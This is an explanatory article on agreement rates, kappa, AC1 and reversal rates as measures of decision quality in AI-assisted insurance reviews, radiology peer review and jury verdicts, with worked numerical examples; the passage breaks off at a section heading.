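# Reviewer Agreement and Reversal Rates as Measures of Quality in AI-Assisted Decisions

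## What the two measures are and what quality means

Organisations use agreement rates and reversal rates to judge how well they make decisions in individual cases, such as whether to pay for an operation, award a disability benefit or take down a post. The agreement rate is the share of cases on which two reviewers reach the same decision. A reversal happens when a review or appeal changes all or part of an issued decision. The reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by a stated total, which may be the appeals decided, the decisions that people could have appealed, or all decisions.

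Organisations now apply both figures to AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system supplies a recommendation, score, summary or draft and a person decides or signs off. Health insurers work this way when they review treatment requests, and so do some agencies that pay public benefits. A judge may look at a computed risk score before setting bail, social media moderators rule on posts that software has flagged, and hospital doctors make diagnoses with a program's suggestion on the screen. Diagnosis differs from the other examples because patients have no formal appeal against it, and corrections come from second opinions or later tests.

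### One request, from submission to appeal

American health insurance is a good example because regulators and accreditors have written down most of the steps. In an invented case, a woman of 78 breaks her hip, and after the operation her hospital doctor wants to move her to a rehabilitation facility. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The plan requires prior authorization for such a stay, meaning the hospital must ask for approval before it delivers the care. The plan's rule covers the stay if the patient is likely to manage three hours of therapy a day by the end of her first week. The hospital sends in a form and forty pages of records.

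Software handles the file first, and may turn faxed pages into searchable text, pull out the diagnosis and compare the details with the coverage criteria. Most health plans do not allow an automated system to refuse a request, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people with low incomes). The system either approves the request or refers it to a human reviewer, who issues any refusal. In the woman's case, the system finds no statement about how much therapy she can manage, so it refers the file with a one-paragraph summary and the recommendation "criteria not met".

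A person then makes the decision. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, as published by FindLaw, require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review any refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The health policy organisation KFF describes similar state laws in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). In this case, the physician reads the summary, skims the records and refuses the stay.

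At this point the plan can record whether the physician and the AI agree, and here they do. If the physician had rejected the recommendation and approved the stay, the plan would have counted an override. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) further divides agreements and overrides by whether the AI's recommendation was correct. The plan's log shows only whether the physician and the AI agreed. A low override rate is therefore equally consistent with a program that is nearly always right and a physician who accepts recommendations without checking them. If the software only sorts files and makes no recommendations, the plan has no overrides to count.

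The physician also had the AI's summary on screen before deciding. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that such summaries may give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. Agreement between a person and an AI system is therefore a different measure from agreement between two people who work separately.

The plan measures agreement between two people later, in its internal quality check. This check is usually called inter-rater reliability, which New Century Health's *Inter Rater Reliability Assessment-Clinical Staff* (2020) describes as consistency in determinations between two or more clinicians. The cleanest version is blinded double review, in which a second physician decides the woman's case without seeing the first physician's decision or the AI's output. The plan repeats this over a sample of files and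 computes the agreement rate, or converts it into kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

Many checks called inter-rater reliability work differently. Humana's *Inter-rater Reliability Testing* (2023), a policy for its Medicaid plan in Louisiana, requires reviewers to take a yearly test of about twenty hypothetical cases, with answers scored as correct or incorrect. Reviewers who score below the 90% goal may not decide requests alone until they have retrained and passed. MedStar Family Choice's *Inter-Rater Reliability/UM Decision Making* (2007), which the Maryland plan last revised in July 2026, uses 25 questions and a goal of 85%. If a reviewer still scores too low after re-education and a retest, a manager audits ten of that person's charts a month for two months. One audit question is whether the review notes support the decision, so the auditor has to know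 what the reviewer decided.

The tests measure the share of answers that match a key, on cases made up or selected for the purpose. In the chart audit, the person giving the second opinion already knows the first. None of this yields an agreement rate as defined above.

Meanwhile, the woman's doctor appeals. The first appeal, called a reconsideration, goes back to the plan, according to *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan* (2019) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. If the plan again refuses all or part of the request, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The contractor C2C took over this second level of appeal on 1 May 2026, according to its *QIC Part C*.

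The woman's case does not get that far. Her doctor adds a letter from a physiotherapist, who reports that she is already managing two sessions a day, and the plan approves the stay, which counts as a reversal. The plan had evidence that the first physician did not. The regulations allow this, since their definition of a reconsideration, in CustomsMobile's *Reconsideration defined*, includes any other evidence that the parties submit. Public benefits work in much the same way. SSA's *The Reconsideration Process* describes the Social Security Administration's first level of appeal, in which a person with no earlier involvement examines the whole case afresh, with any new evidence.

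If nobody had appealed, the refusal would have been just as right or wrong, but there would have been no reversal to record.

### Three meanings of decision quality

People who call a decision good may mean different things. They may mean that it is correct under the governing rules, which here depends on whether the woman's condition met the plan's criterion. They may mean that the plan decides consistently, so that she would have received the same answer from any physician who reviewed her file. Or they may mean that the decision has good results, because she walks again sooner or because the plan avoids paying for a stay that would not have helped her.

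A decision can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. A refusal can follow the rule exactly, and the plan can treat all similar patients alike, but the woman may still end up in a wheelchair because the rule sets the cutoff in the wrong place. A reviewer who bends the rule for one patient may improve that patient's recovery but make the plan less consistent. A refusal that breaks the rule may do no harm if the patient recovers well at home. But she may also lose strength during the weeks of an appeal that she eventually wins, and that loss is a harm even though the plan has corrected its mistake.

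Contracts and standards do not always define quality the same way. Louisiana's model contract for its Medicaid plans, quoted in a Humana policy, requires a plan to ensure that staff "consistently and correctly apply authorization criteria". The same policy includes a narrower requirement from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit that accredits health plans, that a plan evaluate at least once a year how consistently its professionals apply the criteria. A plan could meet the NCQA requirement with an agreement rate alone, but that rate would not show that staff apply the criteria correctly, as Louisiana's contract also requires. In the research literature, Schoeffer and colleagues use "decision quality" only for measures based on the numbers of correct and wrong decisions, which excludes efficiency.

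### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated judgements of the same case give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its user wants to know. An agreement rate measures reliability directly, but its validity as a measure of correctness depends on how the reviewers came to agree.

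Two physicians could review the case of the woman with the broken hip separately, without seeing each other's answer or the AI's, and still make the same mistake. If both left the same training session believing that a patient must manage three hours of therapy on the day of the request, when the rule gives her a week, both would wrongly refuse the stay. They may agree on twenty similar files and be wrong on every one. Blinding keeps each physician from copying the other, but it doesn't remove a misunderstanding they already share. A mistake that two reviewers both make because of a common source is called a shared error. Advice from the same AI system can also be such a source.

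Software can be reliable and wrong on a larger scale. A patient advocate told MACPAC about discovering a serious coding error in one state's prior authorization algorithm that had led to refusals for large numbers of people. A fixed set of rules always gives the same output for the same input, so rerunning those files would have produced perfect agreement.

Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. If the rule allows only one answer and two physicians give different ones, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement does not show which.

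To call both physicians wrong, someone needs a reference standard, meaning the judgement or outcome they treat as correct when scoring a decision. In the example, the standard is the text of the rule, applied to the complete file. An organisation might instead use an expert panel's verdict, a test's answer key, the ruling on appeal or the patient's health six months later. The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by the chosen standard. The same refusals may have a low error rate against the plan's rules and a high one against the patients' later health.

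### Why organisations count agreement and appeals

Ideally, an organisation would check its decisions by comparing each one with the right answer, but it seldom has that answer on record. A case file holds the reviewer's decision and sometimes the reasons for it. To find out what the reviewer should have decided, an expert has to go through the whole file again, and difficult cases may need more than one expert. Results arrive late, and some never arrive. If the plan refuses the rehabilitation stay and the refusal stands, nobody will learn how the woman would have done there.

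States must hire external organisations to review their Medicaid managed care plans, but MACPAC reports that federal guidance does not require those reviewers to assess whether refusals were clinically appropriate. None of the people MACPAC interviewed, who included state officials, insurers and software vendors, said they had developed measures of how well automated prior authorization tools perform.

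Agreement and appeals, by contrast, are easy to count. A second review of a few dozen files gives an agreement rate without anyone having to settle who was right. Appeals take the quality team even less work, since patients and doctors start them and the case system records how each one ended.

Rules also lead organisations to collect these figures. NCQA requires organisations to measure consistency in some way each year to be accredited. A 2024 federal regulation requires Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and their plans, and insurers on the federal insurance marketplace to post yearly prior authorization figures on their websites, including the percentage of standard (non-urgent) requests approved after an appeal. The first set was due by 31 March 2026, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

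### Two questions for any such figure

The meaning of an agreement or reversal rate depends on which cases it covers. If a plan's software approves easy requests automatically, the override rate covers only the requests that went on to a person, so it misses the software's mistaken approvals. Almost all reversed refusals are ones that somebody objected to. Tests of reviewers can also leave people out. Humana exempts staff who have been in the job for less than three months at the time of the test, and MedStar Family Choice exempts those who joined within the previous 90 days, so the scores may not include the least experienced reviewers.

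Readers cannot always tell which decisions the published figures cover, or how many. The federal regulation excludes prescription drugs, lets insurers combine all other services into one percentage, and does not require them to report the underlying counts. KFF points out that an insurer reporting 0% of appeals approved need not disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

The measures also differ in what counts as correct. A plain agreement rate has no standard of correctness, because it records only that two decisions matched. For a reversal rate, the standard is the view of whoever heard the appeal, who may have had documents that the first reviewer never had. Sometimes the standard is the organisation's own past decisions. Mello and colleagues describe AI tools that learn from an insurer's earlier decisions and so treat its historical refusals as "true" signals of what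 was appropriate. A vendor might announce that such a tool matches the insurer's decisions 95% of the time, but the tool would score just as well if the insurer had been refusing the wrong patients for years.

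## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose the plan's quality team wants to know how often two of its physicians, working separately, would decide the same request in the same way. The team must first settle what counts as one decision, which files to use, who reviews them and what each reviewer may see. It must then record both decisions before anyone discusses them, and calculate the rate of agreement last. A mistake at any of these stages changes the result in a way that no formula can correct later.

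### Collecting two independent decisions

The first step in measuring agreement is to choose what counts as one decision. A hospital may submit a single request for a rehabilitation stay, a walking frame, home oxygen and an ambulance transfer. If two physicians differ only on the stay, they agree on 75% of the items but disagree on the request as a whole. Either count is legitimate, but a team that switches from counting requests to counting items can raise its agreement rate without any physician deciding differently.

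Measured agreement also depends on how detailed the categories are. Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, had five people classify 21 papers on conservation management by 23 characteristics. The five largely agreed on whether a paper contained a sensitivity analysis (a check on how far its results depend on its assumptions), but often disagreed on which type it was. Similarly, two physicians may both approve a stay, but one for seven days and the other for fourteen. For most purposes, the best unit to compare is the outcome the patient receives, with partial approval as a separate category.

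Next, the team draws a random sample from all the decisions it wants to describe. Quality teams often prefer to pull files that caused problems, because reviewers learn most from them. Agreement on those files will usually be lower than agreement across all the plan's decisions, and it will shift whenever the team changes what it counts as a problem.

Reviewers can also make a random sample unrepresentative by skipping files. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a Canadian radiology practice where software picked 2,241 earlier examinations at random for a second look. The ten reviewers completed 76% of them, and one completed only 75 of 288. If busy reviewers put off the complicated files, as O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect happens in similar programmes, the files they complete are easier than the real workload. The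 team should therefore publish the completion rate next to the agreement rate.

A plain random sample may contain very few denials. If the plan denies 10% of requests, a sample of 200 files will include about 20 denials. The team can instead draw 100 approvals and 100 denials, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of all requests. Suppose the second physician confirms 96 of the approvals and 70 of the denials. The raw agreement rate is 83%, but the weighted estimate for the whole workload is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70%, or 93.4%. The coefficients described below also need the weighted counts.

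Agreement can depend heavily on which reviewers are paired. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service in which two readers examine every set. Kappa averaged 0.58 but ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 between pairs of readers. Some pairs had shared only a hundred or so cases, so chance explains part of that range. Seniority also played a part, as second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. A plan that always gives the second review to its newest physicians may therefore measure deference. Pairing physicians at random and varying who reviews first avoids this and gives a figure for the whole group.

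A second reader can defer to the first only if they can find out what the first decided, and in the Scottish service they could look it up. The largest comparison of blinded and unblinded second reading comes from England. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records for 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres, where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision for about a third of the women. The readers disagreed on whether to recall a woman for further tests in 3.57% of cases with blinding and 3.37% without it.

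That difference is small because the first reader recalled only about one woman in twenty, so the overall agreement rate almost hides a larger gap among those women. The second reader disagreed with the decision to recall them in 38.6% of cases when blinded and 33.0% when not. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, knowing that made almost no difference to the second. Women were not randomly allocated to the two arrangements, and first readers at the blinded screenings also recalled slightly fewer women, which blinding cannot explain. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between centres. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if second readers tend to go along with a colleague's decision to recall.

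The health plan has to blind the second physician to the first physician's notes as well as to the decision and the AI's output. The second physician should also get the file as it stood on the day of the first decision. Otherwise later evidence, like the physiotherapist's letter in the hip case, could make the two physicians disagree for a reason unrelated to consistency.

Finally, both reviewers have to record their decisions before they discuss the case. In Beher and colleagues' study, the raters' average agreement with the main rater was 45% before group discussion and 88% after it. Most of the disagreements came from mistakes, such as overlooking a passage or entering the wrong code, which the raters corrected once they compared evidence. Some of the rise may instead reflect deference to the main rater, who led the discussions. The other four raters were students, and they changed their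 answers more often than the main rater did. A quality team has good reason to hold such discussions, but if it reports only the agreement after them, readers can't tell how much physicians agree when they work alone, as they do on real requests.

### The agreement rate, kappa, AC1 and alpha

With two reviewers and two possible outcomes, all the results fit into a table of four counts. Here is an invented sample of 100 requests:

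| | Physician B approves | Physician B denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physician A approves** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Physician A denies** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The agreement rate uses the two cells in which the physicians match:

agreement rate = (both approve + both deny) ÷ all cases = (85 + 5) ÷ 100 = 90%

Two physicians who approved nearly everything without reading it would also match most of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to account for this. Kappa requires an estimate of chance agreement, which is how often the two would match if each kept the same approval rate but ignored the files. Here each physician approves 90% of requests, so by chance they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both deny 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%.

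kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The statistician Kilem Gwet uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, reasons that reviewers match by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some of the cases. Nobody can observe how many, so Gwet infers the share from how evenly the decisions divide. An even split between approvals and denials suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided one suggests little. If *p* is the average share of approvals, Gwet's chance agreement for two categories is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). In the example that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the resulting coefficient, AC1, is

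AC1 = (0.90 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18) = 0.88

The first two coefficients gave 0.44 and 0.88 for the same 100 files. A third, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the answers among the files. For this table alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Cohen's kappa fits two reviewers who both decide every case. For three or more reviewers, Fleiss's kappa and the general version of AC1 both use the share of reviewer pairs that match on each case, so a two-to-one split counts as one-third agreement. Alpha is the usual choice when some reviewers skipped some cases, because it can handle missing ratings, as the data-labelling company Scale AI explains in a guide to these measures.

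Many decisions also have ordered outcomes, such as full approval, partial approval and denial. Unweighted kappa counts a disagreement between full and partial approval as heavily as one between full approval and denial. Weighted kappa, weighted alpha and Gwet's AC2 give partial credit for near misses. The analyst chooses how much credit to give, and the choice affects the result, so anyone who publishes a weighted coefficient should publish the weights too. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, a paper on software that marks essays, criticises the popular quadratic weighting because the resulting kappa depends on the rating scale and on how common each score is.

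### Why kappa falls when one outcome is rare

Suppose a second plan also tests two physicians on 100 files. They both approve 45, both deny 45 and split on 10, five each way. Their agreement rate is 90%, the same as at the first plan, but kappa is 0.80 instead of 0.44.

Kappa is lower at the first plan because chance agreement is higher there. At the second plan, each physician approves half the requests, so chance agreement is 50% and perfect agreement would be 50 points higher. The ten disagreements remove 10 of those 50 points, so kappa is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. At the first plan, chance agreement is 82%, which leaves only 18 points. Ten disagreements again remove 10 points, so kappa is 1 − 10/18 = 0.44.

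Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have argued for decades over whether it is a fault. Gwet believes it is. He considers two reviewers who are equally good at recognising both kinds of case and who make their mistakes independently. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of files whatever the mix of cases. But by his formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the files should be denied, 0.61 when a tenth should be and 0.14 when one in a hundred should be. Because the reviewers' skill is the same each time, Gwet concludes that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when one outcome dominates.

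The same numbers also support a defence of kappa. If only 100 of 10,000 requests deserve denial, each of these reviewers rightly denies 95 of them but also wrongly denies 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Of the 590 requests that one reviewer denies, the other denies only about 115, so a patient denied by the first reviewer would get a different answer from the second about four times in five. On this view, a kappa of 0.14 is a fair warning, because reviewers with a 5% error rate are not accurate enough to pick out something so rare.

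AC1 has its own drawback, which is that it can be high even when reviewers decide at random. If two physicians each independently deny a random 10% of files without opening them, they will agree about 82% of the time. Their kappa will be about zero, as it should be for random decisions, but their AC1 will be about 0.78.

Gwet's main example raises a similar doubt. Two raters sort 125 people by whether they have a trait. Both say yes for 118 people and they disagree on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet calls this contrary to intuition, and AC1 for the same table is 0.94. Yet the raters never agreed that anyone lacked the trait. If "no" meant refusing an operation, the negative coefficient would reflect the lack of any agreed refusal better than 0.94 would.

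Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested measures of agreement by experiment in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They asked more than 300 people to judge the lengths of bars on a screen, a task with known right answers, and resampled the judgements into 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, number of answer categories and how lopsided the answers were. The plain agreement rate tracked true reliability best, but it was 13 points too high on average. AC1 came closest to the true level. Kappa was about 31 points too low on average, and in sessions where 99% of the answers fell on one side, it averaged 0.04 when true reliability was 0.56.

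The result depends on how Zhao and colleagues define true reliability, which is the number of agreements on right answers minus the number on wrong ones. Under this definition, a correct match on the common answer counts as much as a correct match on the rare one, an assumption that defenders of kappa reject. Judging the length of a bar is also very different from deciding whether forty pages of records meet a coverage rule.

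The choice of measure depends on what the organisation wants to know. The plain agreement rate shows how often a second physician would give a randomly chosen request the same answer, and kappa adds little to it. If the organisation wants to know whether physicians deny the same requests, the fall in kappa is informative, and AC1 can hide disagreement about denials. In insurance claims and benefits, denials are often the rarer outcome and the one that hurts people, so reports should never give AC1 alone. Organisations should also not use kappa to rank two programmes with different denial rates, because the same number of disagreements can produce a kappa of 0.44 in one and 0.80 in the other.

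### Verbal labels and margins of error

Reports often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the categories as slight agreement for values above zero and up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

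Other scales use different cutoffs. One on the reference site Radiopaedia rates kappas below 0.40 as poor and those above 0.75 as excellent, so a kappa of 0.35 is fair on one scale and poor on the other. No such scale accounts for how common each outcome is. The two plans with 90% agreement would be rated "moderate" and "substantial", and a reader would naturally conclude that the second plan's physicians disagree less often, even though the rates are the same.

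The Landis and Koch labels are even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to it, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. A vendor who did so anyway could describe the first plan's result as "almost perfect".

Fixed pass marks have a similar weakness. Beher and colleagues treated 80% agreement as acceptable in their study but noted that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A plan would do better to base its target on the consequences of a disagreement, which are more serious for a cancer operation than for a walking frame.

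An agreement rate comes from a sample of files, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. For an agreement rate *a* measured on *n* files, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) ÷ *n*). With 90% agreement on 200 files, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%. A rise from 89% in spring to 92% in autumn, on 200 files each time, is not good evidence of improvement. Halving the margin requires four times as many files. With 90% agreement on only 20 files, the formula gives a margin of about 13 points and is itself unreliable.

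The margin for kappa is wider. By the standard large-sample formula, the first plan's kappa of 0.44, based on 100 files, has a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.73, which spans four of Landis and Koch's labels. These formulas also treat each file as independent evidence. If only two physicians reviewed the whole sample, the result describes that pair, and the interval does not account for how differently another pair might have decided.

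### What to report

The full two-by-two table is the best thing to publish, because a reader can compute any of the coefficients from it, and nobody can work back from a lone kappa to the table. Next to it belong two further rates, one for each outcome:

agreement on approvals = 2 × both approve ÷ (A's approvals + B's approvals)

agreement on denials = 2 × both deny ÷ (A's denials + B's denials)

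The second rate is how likely it is that one physician denied a request if the other did. At the first plan, the two physicians issued 20 denials in total, and 10 of them matched a denial by the other physician, so agreement on denials is 50%. The next table compares the two invented plans with the ratings in Gwet's illustration, treating "yes" as approval.

| | First plan | Second plan | Gwet's 125 ratings |
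|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on approvals | 94% | 90% | 97% |
| Agreement on denials | 50% | 90% | 0% |

The bottom row separates the three cases far better than the top row, but it rests on the fewest files. If the first plan doubled its sample to 200 and found the same proportions, only 30 files would involve a denial by either physician, and the 50% would have a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way. When denials matter most, this imprecision is a strong reason to sample extra denials and weight the results.

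The table should come with a short account of how the team collected the data, including what counted as one decision, how the team drew the sample, how many files the reviewers skipped and what the second reviewer could see.

### Radiology peer review

Radiologists have more experience than most professionals of scoring colleagues by agreement. They rarely learn a patient's true diagnosis, so their professional bodies accepted consistency between radiologists as a stand-in for quality. The best-known scheme is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). When radiologists reading a new scan find earlier images of the same part of the body, they also score the earlier report, according to ACR's *RADPEER*. By 2013, more than 10,000 radiologists had taken part, about a third of US radiologists, according to O’Keeffe and colleagues.

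In O'Keeffe and colleagues' version of the scale, 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the earlier report. A score of 2 marks an error that radiologists would not usually avoid, 3 an error they should usually avoid, and 4 an error they should almost always avoid. A 2016 revision cut the scale to three points. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes a version in which 2 is an understandable miss and 3 is a miss that the first reader should have caught.

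Reviewers in the Canadian practice agreed with 99.1% of earlier reports, and in six earlier publications the share ranged from 95.6% to 97.1%. However, RADPEER lacks most of the safeguards described above. The reviewer reads the colleague's report before judging it, which encourages agreement. The reviewer also has the newer images, on which a tumour may have become obvious, and this could make disagreement more likely. Some reviewers are also more lenient than others. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite one institution where individual radiologists gave a score of 2 in between 0% and 7.3% of their reviews. They also cite a study in which the written comments on some cases scored 1 contained criticisms that deserved a 2.

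Leila Bender and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the scale directly in 2012. Godt writes in *AJR*, a news report on the study, that 21 specialist radiologists scored the same 25 cases, all listed as discrepant in the hospital's quality database. Kappa was 0.11, and it rose only to 0.20 when the researchers merged the four scores into two groups. In 20 of the cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. The researchers had picked only disputed cases, so these values don't measure agreement on routine scans, most of which are probably easy to score. But only disputed cases can hurt a colleague's record, and the scores on those cases depended heavily on who reviewed them.

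Reviewers' mistakes also make the people they check look less accurate than they are. In *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 radiologists who each misgraded 17% of scans, and had simulated reviewers with error rates of 13%, 17% or 22% check their work. When every disagreement counted as the first radiologist's error, the measured error rate was about 26%, which was 9.4 percentage points too high. With the weakest reviewers, it was 15 points too high. The radiologist gets 83 of every 100 scans right, but the reviewer misreads some of those and blames the radiologist. The reviewer also overlooks a few real errors by making the same mistake, but too few to offset the correct readings wrongly counted as errors.

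Äijö and colleagues propose a correction called the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate, or BIRAR. Three reviewers first grade each scan in a small set, 300 in the simulation. The method uses how often the reviewers agree on each grade to estimate the probability of each possible true grade, given the grades from the first radiologist and one reviewer. After that, each scan needs only one review. Suppose the radiologist graded a knee ligament as normal and the reviewer graded it as moderately injured. In the simulation, there was a 60% probability that the reviewer was right, a 34% probability that the radiologist was right, and a 6% probability that both were wrong and the injury was severe. Ordinary peer review would count one full error against the radiologist, while BIRAR counts 0.66 of an error, the probability that the radiologist was wrong.

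With 9,000 reviews each, BIRAR's typical estimate was 0.6 points below the true error rate, while the typical estimate from a majority vote of three reviewers, which covered fewer scans, was 2.9 points above it. Estimates for individual radiologists still varied by about five points in each direction. BIRAR needs a separate set of triple-reviewed scans for each type of finding, and a new set when the panel of reviewers changes much.

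The evidence for BIRAR so far comes from a simulation in which the true grades were known. Six of the seven authors list Covera Health, a New York company, as a present or former employer. BIRAR also derives its standard from the consensus within the group, so it will treat an error that the whole group shares as correct, even with more data.

Much of the profession has lost faith in the scores. ACR's *Accreditations for Peer learning New Pathway* quotes a 2017 article in *Radiology* that urged regulators to accept peer learning instead, in which colleagues review one another's cases to learn from them. In 2021 the college agreed to accept such programmes for accreditation. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, who led that effort, said in ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that score-based review validly measures radiologists' performance or meaningfully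 affects it. A practice that chooses peer learning must promise in writing to keep the material out of individual performance evaluations.

The scores still exist, though. The college has since announced RADPEER QI, a successor to RADPEER that keeps the peer review workflow and adds case conferences and a record of learning opportunities.

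## When agreement shows that decisions are correct

Under the simplest assumptions about how reviewers make mistakes, a short formula estimates accuracy from an agreement rate. Most of the difficulties with this estimate arise because real reviewers depart from those assumptions.

### From agreement to accuracy

Take a yes-or-no decision with one right answer, and two reviewers who are each right with probability *p*. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one on a given file makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p* × *p*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), because with only two possible answers two wrong decisions always match. The agreement rate *A* is therefore

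*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two physicians who are each right on 90% of files agree on 81% + 1% = 82% of them. Working backwards means solving the equation for *p*:

*p* = ½ × (1 ± √(2*A* − 1))

With 82% agreement the square root is 0.8, so *p* is either 0.9 or 0.1. Physicians who were wrong on 90% of files would both be wrong on 81% and both right on 1%, so they too would agree on 82%. A larger sample can't show which value is correct, because the agreement rate counts matching answers whether they are right or wrong. To conclude that *p* is 0.9, someone has to know from another source that the physicians are right more often than wrong.

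It is safe to assume that reviewers are right more often than wrong across a health plan's whole workload, but less safe for a single type of request. If two physicians had both misread the therapy rule for rehabilitation stays, they would agree often, and anyone who took the larger root as their accuracy would wrongly report that it was high.

If we don't assume independence, agreement gives only an upper limit on the less accurate physician's accuracy. If two physicians disagree on 10 of 100 files, one of them is wrong on each of the ten, so the less accurate physician has made at least five errors. That physician's accuracy is at most (1 + *A*) ÷ 2, or 95% when agreement is 90%. Agreement doesn't set a minimum, since both could be wrong on all 90 files where they agree.

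### Judges and juries

Courts seldom learn whether a defendant was really guilty, which makes jury verdicts a natural test for the formula. The statistician Bruce Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, applied it to two American studies that had collected a second opinion on each trial. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 criminal jury trials how they would have decided the case themselves. The National Center for State Courts put the same question to judges in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington in 2000 and 2001. In the newer study, as Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) explain in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, the questionnaire asked judges to answer before the jury returned its verdict. Spencer used the 290 newer trials that ended in a verdict:

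| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge would acquit** | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| **Judge would convict** | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judge and jury agreed in 77% of these trials and in 80% of the older ones. Both convict in most trials, so chance alone would produce 62% agreement in either study. Kappa is therefore only 0.38 for the newer trials and 0.47 for the older. The formula gives a jury accuracy of 87% for the newer trials and 89% for the older.

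Spencer treats these figures as upper limits. The reasons become clear once the formula allows the judge and the jury to differ in accuracy and their errors to be linked:

*A* = *p*(*p* + *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p* − *d*) + *g*

Here *p* is the jury's accuracy, *d* is how much more accurate the judge is, and *g* is the agreement beyond what independent errors would produce. In the simple formula, *d* and *g* are both zero.

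If judges are more accurate than juries, the simple formula overestimates the jury's accuracy. If judges are right 10 percentage points more often, 77% agreement implies a jury accuracy of 82%. Spencer finds it plausible that judges have some advantage, because they know the law better and sometimes see evidence that the jury does not.

The extra agreement, *g*, can arise because some trials are harder than others for everybody. In one part of the older data, judges called the evidence clear in 675 trials and close in 516. Judge and jury agreed in 91% of the clear trials and 59% of the close ones. The formula gives an accuracy of 87% when applied to all 1,191 trials together, and 85% when applied to each group separately and then averaged. Pooling easy and hard cases therefore raises the accuracy estimate by about two points here.

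Shared errors can add much more. Suppose that a misreading picked up in training makes both of the plan's physicians wrong on 5 files in every 100, and that on the other 95 each is independently right 95% of the time. They agree on all five misread files and on 90.5% of the rest, or 91% overall. From this, the formula estimates 95.3% accuracy, but each physician is right on only 90.3% of files. The estimate misses about half of their errors because the formula counts each shared error as a match, and matches raise the estimate. For the newer jury trials, removing 6.5 points of extra agreement would lower the estimate from 87% to 82%, and removing 13.7 points would lower it to 76%.

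Linked errors could also make the estimate too low. A jury that senses which verdict the judge prefers might react against it, and the two would then agree less often than if their errors were independent. Spencer regards this as the exception, since judge and jury hear the same witnesses and face the same community pressures. The figure of "at most 87%" depends on that judgement, and on the judges being at least as accurate as the juries on average. It also applies only to the trials studied. The researchers had chosen the four courts for a study of hung juries (juries that cannot reach a verdict), and Spencer warns against extending the figure even to other trials in the same courts.

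The limit holds whether a correct verdict means that the prosecution proved its case to the legal standard or that the defendant committed the crime. The second meaning allows more shared errors. If a convincing liar persuades both judge and jury, they may apply the law properly to the evidence they heard and still convict the wrong person.

### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

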